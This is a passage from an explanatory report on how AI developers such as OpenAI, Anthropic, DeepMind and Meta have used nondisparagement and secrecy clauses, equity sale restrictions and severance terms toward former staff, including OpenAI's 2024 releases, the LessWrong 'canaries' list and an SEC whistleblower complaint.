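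Under the priority rule, OpenAI assured current employees that they could sell the full $10 million, but it assured former employees of only $2 million. Earlier rounds had used the same two figures, but $2 million was now a minimum for former employees instead of a maximum. Goldman's source put the total stock eligible for sale at $2 billion, or about $5 million per person. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, $400 million of that stock would have had no buyer, and former employees would have borne the shortfall.

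The treatment of competitors changed more clearly. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, seemed to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI shares they still owned. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part. Under the earlier rules, OpenAI would have kept all three out of the official offer, and it arguably had as strong a commercial reason to exclude them as any former employees.

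In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion in shares. Each person could sell up to $30 million, and about 75 people reached that limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI had tripled the limit at investors' request, which suggests that buyer demand can affect these limits as much as the company's attitude to its staff. The two-year holding rule still applied, and for many sellers this was the first chance to cash out since ChatGPT launched.

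Some sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. These charitable accounts give the donor an immediate tax deduction and pay out to charities later. OpenAI was therefore still letting at least some holders donate equity, though this doesn't show that former employees could donate on the same terms as current ones.

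OpenAI held another share sale in 2026, of about $7 billion, and again let current and former employees take part. Calcalist, citing Bloomberg, noted that OpenAI bought the shares itself, whereas earlier rounds had relied on investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital. In such a sale, shareholders depend even more on the company because it controls the money as well as the permission to sell.

None of the reports on these sales names a critic whom OpenAI excluded. That is mildly reassuring, especially since former employees took part in every sale, but it isn't strong evidence, because anyone excluded might keep quiet in the hope of joining the next one.

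Anthropic's employees also sold shares while the company was private. In 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion. By February 2026 Anthropic was offering current and former employees a much larger sale, worth $5 billion to $6 billion, at a valuation of about $350 billion (Gülen, 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*).

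Anthropic's 2025 limits applied to current and former staff alike, so they did not penalise anyone for leaving. But a seller who could sell only a fifth of her shares still depended on the company for the chance to sell the rest. A generous sale reduces that dependence, because an employee who has turned several million dollars of shares into cash is in a better financial position to risk offending the company. The 2025 and 2026 sales probably made many OpenAI employees more independent, though the 75 or so who reached the limit may have had a great deal left to sell.

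### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. Shareholders no longer have to wait for the company to organise a sale, but most can't sell all their shares at once. Under a lock-up, holders agree not to sell for a fixed period after an IPO, so that a rush of sales doesn't push the price down.

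Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes in advance how many shares they will sell, when, and at what price. US rules require employees to wait at least 30 days after setting up a plan before they sell, and Anthropic is requiring many to wait 60. If the share price stayed the same, an employee with $5 million in shares could sell $500,000 on the first day, $1.75 million after the results, and the remaining $2.75 million only through a plan.

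The lock-up also covers former employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported that the prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, groups them with current employees for the first release of shares. Further releases follow on listed dates through 2027. Anthropic's seven co-founders must wait longest and cannot sell most of their stock for up to 365 days, as Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) also noted.

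A lock-up delays a sale, as exclusion from a tender does, but it gives the company much less leverage over a particular critic. Anthropic published its lock-up dates in advance, and they apply to whole groups of shareholders. A former employee can look up when her shares become free and then sell them through a broker without an invitation. The chance of exclusion in Ruth's calculation therefore falls close to zero once the restrictions lapse.

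Ruth may still lose money by speaking if her criticism lowers the share price. If she held $5 million in listed shares and her account of a rushed safety test lowered the price by 2%, she would lose $100,000 on paper. Selling first would be legally risky, because insider-trading law restricts trading on important information that the public doesn't have. But one person's criticism will rarely move the share price of a company this large, and ordinary swings are much bigger. Within about two weeks of the listing, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price and then climbed to 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

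The trading plans may also affect what employees know. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive financial information internally, since employees could not quickly trade on it. More employees might then know about the company's problems, but their confidentiality duties would still apply.

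OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026, so its current and former employees still needed its consent to sell. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027. The prospect of a listing should make exclusion less frightening, because missing a tender matters less to someone who expects to sell on the open market within months. If Ruth thought that being unable to sell until the listing would reduce the value of her $5 million by only 10%, the same 10% chance of exclusion would cost her $50,000 in expectation. Each postponement would raise that figure.

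## What did Anthropic's severance agreements contain, and what is known of other developers?

Anthropic also asked some departing staff to promise secretly not to criticise it, but it offered severance pay in return and did not threaten anyone's vested equity. The practice became public in mid-2024, weeks after Vox published OpenAI's documents. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it, harm its business or tell anyone about the commitment.

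Habryka said he was relying on private information he could not share. He would not estimate how many people had signed, and he used "employee" to cover both current and former staff so that nobody could identify his sources. When one reader worried that a source had broken a contract by telling him, he declined to say whether that had happened. Relying on unnamed sources is hard to avoid when a clause is secret, because outsiders can learn of it only if a signer breaks the promise or the company lifts it.

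A former and a current Anthropic employee soon replied. The former employee, who had left in June 2023, said the company had never offered him such an agreement. The current employee said he had never been offered one either and would refuse it. Neither reply contradicted Habryka, whose claim covered only some employees. The current employee's reply was also limited evidence, because OpenAI's staff had typically not seen their exit papers until they left.

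### What Anthropic conceded

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same discussion that the company had included nondisparagement terms "by default in severance agreements" and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had come to see this routine use as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against signers who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. Jack Clark, another founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position.

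He added that Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity. Neither Habryka nor any former employee in the discussion accused it of doing so.

Not everyone who left had signed an agreement, despite the phrase "by default". Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, which would explain why the man who left in 2023 never saw an agreement. The foreign employment contracts were in one way more restrictive, because employees accepted them on joining. They were bound while they still worked there and had no separate payment to turn down.

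The date suggests that Anthropic began revising its severance agreements about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI, but it told the public only after Habryka's post. One participant asked why it had waited, and another pointed out that legal revisions take time. But before it finished rewriting its templates, the company could have announced that former staff were free to mention the clauses.

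### The argument over "unclear"

McCandlish had also written that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether a signer could disclose the promise. Habryka replied that this looked like a straightforward lie, and that the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers to mention the promise.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, then supported his factual claims. Nanda had worked at Anthropic for six months and signed a separation agreement when he left in mid-2022. He said the agreement very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. He later published the clause, in which both sides agreed to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances of his departure.

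"Unclear" therefore doesn't describe Nanda's agreement, though it may describe others. One participant quoted a severance template his law firm had given him for his own startup, which required the "terms and contents" of the letter to be kept secret. Someone who signed that could reasonably wonder whether she was allowed to say that she had promised not to criticise the company. Nanda added that he would not be very surprised if McCandlish had been unaware that his agreement existed.

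In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that the company was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said everyone could now talk about having signed one, even if a secrecy clause had previously prevented it. Habryka had asked for a plain confirmation that such agreements existed, and this comment confirmed it only indirectly. But signers no longer had to work out whether the wording of their own agreements was ambiguous.

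### What Nanda signed

Nanda received cash for signing and had no equity that Anthropic could have threatened. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and the promise also protected Anthropic's directors, officers and employees. The clause had no end date and, because of the word "or", covered true criticism as well as false statements.

The agreement still allowed him to make disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects, report crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities, and take part in investigations. It also exempted his farewell letter to colleagues.

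Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate for him. It recommended one but was willing to pay for another he chose. Nanda won changes to other parts of the agreement and did not contest the concealed clause. This was much better treatment than a seven-day deadline and a warning about equity, and he called it good and ethical. But even good legal advice can't tell a signer what she will later want to say, and Nanda also wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the money.

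After the discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it lifted both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. He then said he had little to criticise. He was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety work to friends, although he worried about its willingness to advance AI capabilities and intensify competition between developers.

Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had meant. If both men were right, at least two people had received such an offer, but Anthropic did not give a total.

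### Permission, non-enforcement and release

McCandlish's comments did not release every signer from the promise itself. When Nanda asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the agreements on subjects other than safety, the company fully released him but did not answer the general question. Nanda encouraged others to write to the company but warned that he couldn't guarantee it would release them all.

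Anthropic also did not announce a release for people with mutual agreements. McCandlish wrote that the company would keep honouring its own obligations under them, which left open what the other parties still owed Anthropic. Nanda's case shows that someone with a mutual agreement could be fully released, at least if they asked.

Suppose Ruth, the former model tester, had signed a concealed nondisparagement clause in exchange for her $60,000 in severance. What she could say would depend on which of three concessions the company had made.

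| Ruth's statement | Permission to reveal the clause | Promise not to enforce it on safety | Full release from both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I signed a nondisparagement clause" | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |
| "Leadership cut corners on testing" | Still a breach | Allowed in practice | Allowed |
| "Leadership treats junior staff badly" | Still a breach | Still a breach | Allowed |
| "The test found X", if the result is confidential | Still a breach | Probably still a breach of her confidentiality duties | Still a breach of her confidentiality duties |

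Anthropic gave everyone the first two concessions and gave Nanda the third. The second is less secure than a release because the contract stays in force and the signer has to trust the company to keep its word. A court might hold Anthropic to a public promise that a former employee had relied on, but she would have to argue this after being sued. She would also have to judge what counts as a safety concern. An account of a rushed test clearly does, but a complaint about Anthropic's lobbying on AI regulation may not, which worried several people in the discussion.

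### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

As written, the secrecy clause Nanda signed was at least as strict as OpenAI's, because it explicitly barred disclosing that the agreement existed. The two companies' agreements differed more in what a person lost by refusing to sign.

| | OpenAI before May 2024 | Anthropic before June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered for the promise | Usually only equity the employee had already vested | Severance money |
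| Threatened for refusing | Loss of vested equity, or in one case exclusion from share sales | Loss of the severance money |
| Secrecy | Terms confidential; Vox reported that acknowledging the agreement was a violation | Terms and existence confidential in Nanda's agreement; other wording may have been less clear |
| Duration | Lifelong | No end date in Nanda's clause |

Habryka thought both cases were similarly bad for public discussion. Outsiders trying to judge a company hear nothing from a signer, whether she agreed to stay silent to gain $60,000 or to avoid losing $900,000.

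Several participants objected to the comparison. The man with the startup templates argued that someone who declines ordinary severance loses only a few weeks' or months' pay that she had not yet earned. He also defended the clauses, saying that a dismissed employee may not fully know why she lost her job and the company can't easily correct her in public.

How much the price matters depends on how strongly people want to speak. If ten departing employees with criticisms valued the freedom to make them at $25,000, $50,000 and so on up to $250,000, a payment of $60,000 would silence two of them. A threat to equity with an expected cost of $140,000, the figure from Ruth's earlier calculation, would silence five, including people who care much more about speaking. The threat would distort the evidence more in this example, and the gap would widen if the company offered severance only to those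 it dismissed.

This reasoning assumes that people know the value of their freedom to speak when they sign, and Nanda's regret suggests that some don't. It also leaves out secrecy. An outsider who knows that some of ten silent former employees may have signed a concealed clause can't tell whose silence to discount. Habryka's view is therefore strongest where the promise is secret, while his critics have the better argument about how many people a payment will silence. Anthropic's decision to let everyone reveal the clauses addressed the secrecy, which was the problem common to both companies' agreements.

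One participant proposed a narrower contract that would still address the employer's main worry. The company could pay a dismissed employee not to complain about her dismissal, but let her say that she had accepted the deal. She could still criticise the company's later conduct using public information.

### Anthropic's written policy

Anthropic has since promised not to use nondisparagement terms that "could impede or discourage" current staff, job applicants or former staff from speaking publicly about safety problems at the company. The commitment appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, which took effect on 8 July 2026. If Anthropic does offer an agreement with a nondisparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the signer from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

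This rules out concealed clauses of the kind Nanda signed, and it goes further than McCandlish's comment because the clause itself must contain the safety exception. But it allows Anthropic to pay a departing employee not to criticise its management or products. It doesn't define "safety concerns", expressly release people who signed before 2024, or affect confidentiality agreements.

Anthropic treats outside experts who review its risk reports similarly. They must keep confidential information secret, but the company does not otherwise limit what they publish, including concerns about its conduct.

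A former employee who received an agreement that broke the policy could complain through Anthropic's system for reporting violations. In 2024 a staff member explained that reports went by default to the officer responsible for the policy, who was then McCandlish. Anyone who distrusted him could report to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei handled the reports, according to the staff member. Critics wanted a recipient more independent of the company's leaders. Anthropic (2026) later announced that it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Under version 3.4, any report about the responsible officer's conduct must go to at least one board member, and the company promises protection from retaliation for people who report.

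The policy is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The 2026 rewrite already dropped a larger commitment, which was to reduce the risks of Anthropic's models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. However, Anthropic must publish any change by the day it takes effect, so outsiders could see if it formally dropped the promise on nondisparagement. A third party is also supposed to review about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, though the policy does not explicitly require the reviewer to examine severance agreements.

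Later departures are consistent with the promise but hardly test it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter describing constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He gave no specifics, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, two current employees publicly agreed with him.

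These people evidently felt able to criticise Anthropic or endorse criticism of it. But Sharma and Coxon had both resigned, and Anthropic's nondisparagement terms were mainly in severance agreements, which usually go to people who lose their jobs. The accounts of their departures do not include any exit terms the company may have offered them. An agreement Anthropic gave to someone it dismissed after June 2024 would be better evidence, but none appears to be public.

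### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The lifelong promise that some British researchers at Google DeepMind found in autumn 2026 was in their employment contracts, as with the foreign contracts that Anthropic admitted using. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain also had non-compete clauses, which kept them from joining competitors for up to a year after leaving, with pay. California, where many of DeepMind's competitors are based, makes such clauses void for almost all employees.

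A non-compete clause can discourage criticism without forbidding it, because a researcher who expects a year of pay after leaving may fear losing it if she angers the company. At Ruth's salary, a year's pay would be about $360,000, six times her severance offer. Whether DeepMind could stop paying a critic would depend on contracts that have not become public. By the time a researcher feels free to share what she knows about how a company tests its models, that knowledge may also be out of date.

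Meta's best-documented case is that of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who did not work on AI models. After Meta dismissed her in 2017, she signed a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause. When she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator requiring her to stop promoting it. Meta enforced the clause against a former insider with a large audience more than seven years after she left, though companies may seldom enforce such clauses. The case doesn't show what Meta asks of its AI researchers today.

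No xAI exit agreement appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company asks departing staff not to criticise it or what it offers in return. The lack of a leaked document is weak evidence that no such clause exists, since Nanda's agreement with Anthropic stayed secret for about two years.

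## Whom did OpenAI release in 2024, and who may still be bound?

On 23 May 2024, the day after Vox published the exit documents, OpenAI wrote to former employees and gave up most of what those documents had demanded. It made an exception for people whose agreements were mutual. It described what it was giving up in several ways, some of which protect former employees better than others.

### What the memo promised

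CNBC saw the memo, and NBC Los Angeles carried its report. In the memo, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told the recipient she had to sign a general release with a nondisparagement clause to keep her vested units. It then said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". This promise protected people who had refused to sign. As worded, it also protected people OpenAI had dismissed, even though the holding company's papers had allowed their units to be reduced to zero.

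OpenAI also wrote that it would not enforce any other nondisparagement or non-solicitation terms the person might have signed. A non-solicitation term typically bars a former employee from recruiting the company's staff or taking its customers.

OpenAI said publicly that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Because the first commitment covered only standard papers, OpenAI could still negotiate such a clause with a particular executive.

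In late July, OpenAI was still describing the revision of its contracts as in progress, according to The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*. On 1 August, a spokesperson said the company had updated its documents.

The memo did not address everything that worried former staff. Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI Fallout* that it did not mention access to share sales or OpenAI's claimed right to buy holders out, both of which the company partly addressed the following month. As CNBC described it, the memo also left out the clause that kept the exit agreement's terms secret.

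### A release and a promise not to enforce

A release ends an obligation, so if Ruth had signed OpenAI's exit agreement and the company then released her from the ban on criticism, the ban would no longer bind her, and a later chief executive could not revive it without her consent.

If OpenAI promised not to enforce the ban, as Anthropic did for safety concerns, the ban would still be in her contract, and she would have to trust OpenAI to keep its word. A statement that the company does not *intend* to enforce the ban protects her even less, because OpenAI could change its mind without breaking a promise.

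OpenAI used all of these forms. It referred to releasing people in its public statement, but said in the memo that it would not enforce the terms. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, former employees quoted two other wordings from their own emails.

| What OpenAI wrote to the signer | Ban on criticism | Secrecy about the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Still in the contract, though OpenAI says it has no plan to use it | Same as the ban on criticism |
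| It "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Ended | Still in force |

The second email went to the person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had never held equity. It had the stronger wording on criticism but left the secrecy clause in place, so the person asked the company for permission before mentioning the ban. The first email used weaker wording but covered the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause.

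Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, said OpenAI told her informally by email that it would release her from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation provisions of her general release. For other documents she had signed, it said only that it did not intend to enforce such provisions. She understood that OpenAI had released some people from their entire agreement. She also noticed that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, and was unsure of an email's legal status.

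Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, doubted that the memo bound OpenAI. The two sides had not signed a new agreement, the former employees had given nothing in return, and whoever wrote the memo may not have had the authority to make such a promise.

Where OpenAI used the word "releasing", the objection that it got nothing in return is probably the weakest of these, because under section 1541 of California's Civil Code a written release can end an obligation even if the other side gives nothing new for it. The doubt about authority also faded once senior executives repeated the commitment in public. But Mowshowitz was right about the word "intend", and someone who received only that wording would have been wise to ask for a signed release.

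OpenAI was unlikely to sue anyone who received either email. Barnes thought it would be totally against the company's interests to sue over reasonable criticism about safety, whatever the contract said. The difference in wording matters most to people who are cautious, or who plan to say something so damaging that the company might sue despite the bad publicity.

### The people the memo left out

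OpenAI did not say how many people had mutual agreements or who they were, and none of the agreements was public. Piper, the reporter who broke the story, wrote in the discussion of the canaries post that those people included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had left OpenAI to start the company. She did not explain how she knew about Sutskever's agreement. Hilton, a former employee who had signed a nondisparagement agreement, made a "strong guess" that the exception for mutual agreements covered only the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

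OpenAI could have released people from their obligations under mutual agreements while still honouring its own promise to keep quiet about them. It could defend the exception on the ground that individuals also benefited from these agreements and might still want that protection, but a one-sided release would have preserved it. Anthropic later released Nanda from an agreement that was also mutual.

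If Hilton was right, the exception affected few people, but they were among those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. Sutskever had helped lead the superalignment team until that month. Silence from Anthropic's founders is a smaller loss, because their inside knowledge of OpenAI was more than three years old by then and outsiders would have discounted criticism from the heads of a competitor anyway.

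People who left OpenAI early were a separate case. According to the canaries post, OpenAI had used lifelong nondisparagement terms "since at least 2017", while Kwon told staff in the message leaked to Vox that the provision on cancelling equity dated from 2019. The two dates are consistent because the ban on criticism is older than the threat to equity.

Someone who left in 2018 might therefore be bound by the ban without ever having held a unit, and the memo about "Vested Units" was not written for people like her. Piper found that people who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, but those who wrote to OpenAI's human resources staff could reliably get released. Someone who had moved to another field might not have followed the news and so might not know to ask.

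It was also unclear at first how many of the people who left later had heard from the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which could mean nearly all of them or little more than half. A commenter under *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that the company had not used the word "all". OpenAI could have written only to some people and still got the same favourable headlines, because anyone it skipped would have been forbidden to say so. The commenter suspected that it might have skipped well-known safety researchers especially.

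### The "canaries" list

The suspicion led a LessWrong user called aysja to attempt a count. On 30 May 2024 aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which asked former employees who were free of the terms to say so. The name comes from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for its customers' data. If such a demand arrives, the company takes the notice down, which warns customers without breaking the secrecy order.

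The post's spreadsheet of former OpenAI staff drew partly on data supplied by AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety. The post described the list as incomplete and offered to update the entry of anyone who commented or emailed. It concluded from the list that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released.

The first figure counts people who had worked at OpenAI and might have signed, because nobody outside the company could count signatures. Some of those people had left before any equity vested, some had refused, and OpenAI had apparently never asked others. According to a footnote, seven had publicly said they were not subject to the terms. They included Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, as well as Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either had not signed or had never received the offer.

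What alarmed the writers most was where some of the people on the list now worked. An early version of the post counted at least 12 in AI policy and six in safety evaluations. The later version named five in leading positions:

| Person | Post in mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute |
| Bilva Chandra | Senior AI policy adviser, US National Institute of Standards and Technology |
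| Charlotte Stix | Head of governance, Apollo Research, which tests AI models |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic, working on policy and evaluations |

The post did not claim that any of these people had signed, and it invited those who were not bound to say so. Four others had already done so and been removed from the list. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed, and Barnes said OpenAI had recently released her.

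Three out of four respondents had never signed, which suggests that the estimate of 500 people bound was too high. But non-signers could answer without any risk, so they were probably the quickest to reply, and their share of the full list may have been much lower.

The writers argued that the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate or regulate AI who was legally barred from criticising a leading developer. Hilton thought this exaggerated the problem. Evaluators and officials already have a reason not to criticise individual companies, since they want to appear impartial, and several of the jobs required people to give up or donate any shares in AI companies.

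Another participant replied that an evaluation that rated OpenAI below its competitors might count as disparagement under the agreement. An evaluator who still held units would also have reason to worry about them, even if she had never broken the agreement. Hilton partly agreed. He called it highly inappropriate that OpenAI had issued the agreements so widely and without allowing people to disclose them, and he accepted that the harm grew with the signer's prominence.

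An agency can ask a new official about her investments and require her to sell them, which removes the financial conflict but leaves in place any promise not to criticize OpenAI. If she had also promised to keep her exit agreement's terms secret, the agency might never learn about the ban on criticism and so could not decide whether to keep her away from work on OpenAI. This was a stronger objection to the agreements than the claim that any named official had softened a judgement, for which nobody in the discussion offered evidence.

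### Was the release wider than five people?

Piper answered in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released most people. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the reversal, and all of them later told her it had released them. She saw nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out for release while leaving most others bound. Many more former employees had since confirmed to her that they had been released too.

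She also knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, apart from people with mutual agreements. She had invited anyone still bound to contact her on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and thought she would probably have heard from them anonymously if there were any. OpenAI would have found it hard to secretly break a public promise to hundreds of former employees, and would have gained little by doing so.

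Her first six contacts had all been released, which makes a token release very unlikely. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former employees, the chance that all six would be among them would be one in 64. If it had released four-fifths, the chance would be about one in four, so six cases could easily miss a fifth who were still bound. The later confirmations make a group that large less likely. The contacts were not a random sample, but OpenAI is unlikely to have favored people who were willing to talk to a reporter about it.

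Hilton confirmed that OpenAI had released him and believed that most former employees were in the same position. He gave several reasons why others had not announced their release: some still worried about legal ambiguity or other forms of retaliation, some were still deciding what to say, most people do not want to be associated with a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise their former employer. The secrecy clause that worried the 2017 employee was a further reason, because announcing a release could breach it.

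The post's writers accepted that few ordinary employees would speak up, but were still surprised that so few people in policy and evaluation jobs had. They feared that OpenAI had not released a few important people, and Piper's evidence could not rule this out. Leaving aside Clark, who probably had a mutual agreement as one of Anthropic's leaders, Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone named in the post who had ever been bound, though she did not know which of them had been.

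The post still gave a count of five in February 2026, and nobody appears to have published a later tally. The count is best read as the number of people who had chosen to speak publicly within days of receiving an email. Piper's private contacts are much better evidence of how widely OpenAI released people.

### What OpenAI told the senators

Five US senators (four Democrats and an independent), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). In the second question, they asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements against current and former employees. In the third, they asked it to commit to removing "any other provisions" that it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, for example by stopping them from selling equity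 in tender offers. If OpenAI would not do this, the senators wanted to know why, and what internal protections would keep it from using those provisions against whistleblowers.

Kwon, whose name had been on the letters warning departing staff about their units, replied for OpenAI on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that he pledged the company would not enforce nondisparagement agreements, except mutual ones. Like the memo, this was still a promise not to enforce, with the same exception, but going back on it would be more embarrassing because it was made to Congress.

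The next day OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois went further, saying the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Altman likewise wrote on X that OpenAI had voided the terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. Neither statement mentioned mutual agreements.

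Bourgeois and Altman were more likely summarizing the policy Kwon had set out a day earlier than voiding the terms for everyone, which would also have freed Sutskever and Anthropic's founders. A person with a mutual agreement could quote their statements in court, but OpenAI could cite Kwon's letter against her.

Outsiders had no documents that could settle the matter. Staff for Republican Senator Chuck Grassley had asked OpenAI in July for its past and current employment agreements, but his spokesperson said the company had not yet provided them. Grassley gave OpenAI until 15 August to answer a further letter.

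Asked about tender offers, Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity. He added that messages to staff and former staff in May and July had confirmed that the company would not do so, whatever agreements they had signed, and that it had updated its documents to match. This addressed who owned the units, but the senators had asked about permission to sell them. The reply did not commit OpenAI to give up its power to exclude a critic from a share sale, explain why it wanted to keep that power, or describe any safeguard against its misuse.

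The omission is odd because OpenAI could have given a partly reassuring answer. It had told equity holders only the month before that current and former employees would have the same sales limit. It could easily have said that it would never exclude anyone for criticising the company, unless it wanted to keep that option or its lawyers were reluctant to restrict its discretion in writing. Former employees who still held units could not tell which explanation was right.

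## What did the complaint to the SEC allege, and what came of it?

In June 2024, while OpenAI was still rewriting its exit papers, one or more insiders filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling shares and other investments. Until then, the public argument had mostly been about former employees who could not criticise the company publicly. The complaint alleged something more serious, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged employees from reporting misconduct to the government.

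### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The whistleblowers relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme that pays people whose original information helps the SEC win a case, and it bars their employers from retaliating. The SEC (2011) adopted the rule as part of that programme, and it took effect on 12 August 2011.

The rule, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from doing anything to "impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, except for agreements covering certain information about lawyers' work for their clients.

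These are only examples, so a company can break the rule in other ways. The SEC's position is that asking someone to sign a restrictive clause can be enough. It first penalised a company for such wording in 2015. KBR, an engineering firm in Houston, had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC (2015) knew of no apparent instance of KBR stopping anyone from contacting the agency, but objected to the statement's "potential chilling effect". In the order, as quoted in a case database at NYU, the SEC based its reasoning on the rule's purpose, which is to encourage people to report.

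The SEC has a practical reason not to wait until a company enforces a clause. An employee who believes she needs permission to call the SEC may never call, and the company then has nothing to enforce. If the agency could act only after a threat or a lawsuit, it could never punish the clauses that were most effective at keeping employees silent.

The rule can also reach a private company like OpenAI. It applies to any "person", and private companies can commit securities fraud too, since they sell securities to investors and often to their own staff. In September 2023 the SEC settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, and an SEC regional director warned that the rule bound "both private and public companies" (SEC, 2023). *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* (Calitri) describes the case as the agency's first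 under the rule against a private company that was not a broker or investment adviser.

Not everyone accepts such a broad reading. In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop called the rule "outrageously broad" because on its face it covers any action by anyone that impedes a whistleblower. He had already questioned whether the agency's authority extends that far in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*. KBR and Monolith both settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on his objections in either case, though OpenAI could have afforded to litigate them.

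### A complaint, a letter and a senator's questions

News coverage often confused the complaint with a letter about it. The complaint, which had copies of OpenAI's agreements attached, is not public. The press obtained a seven-page letter dated 1 July 2024 from the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) broke the story on 13 July. The newspaper had obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which said legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

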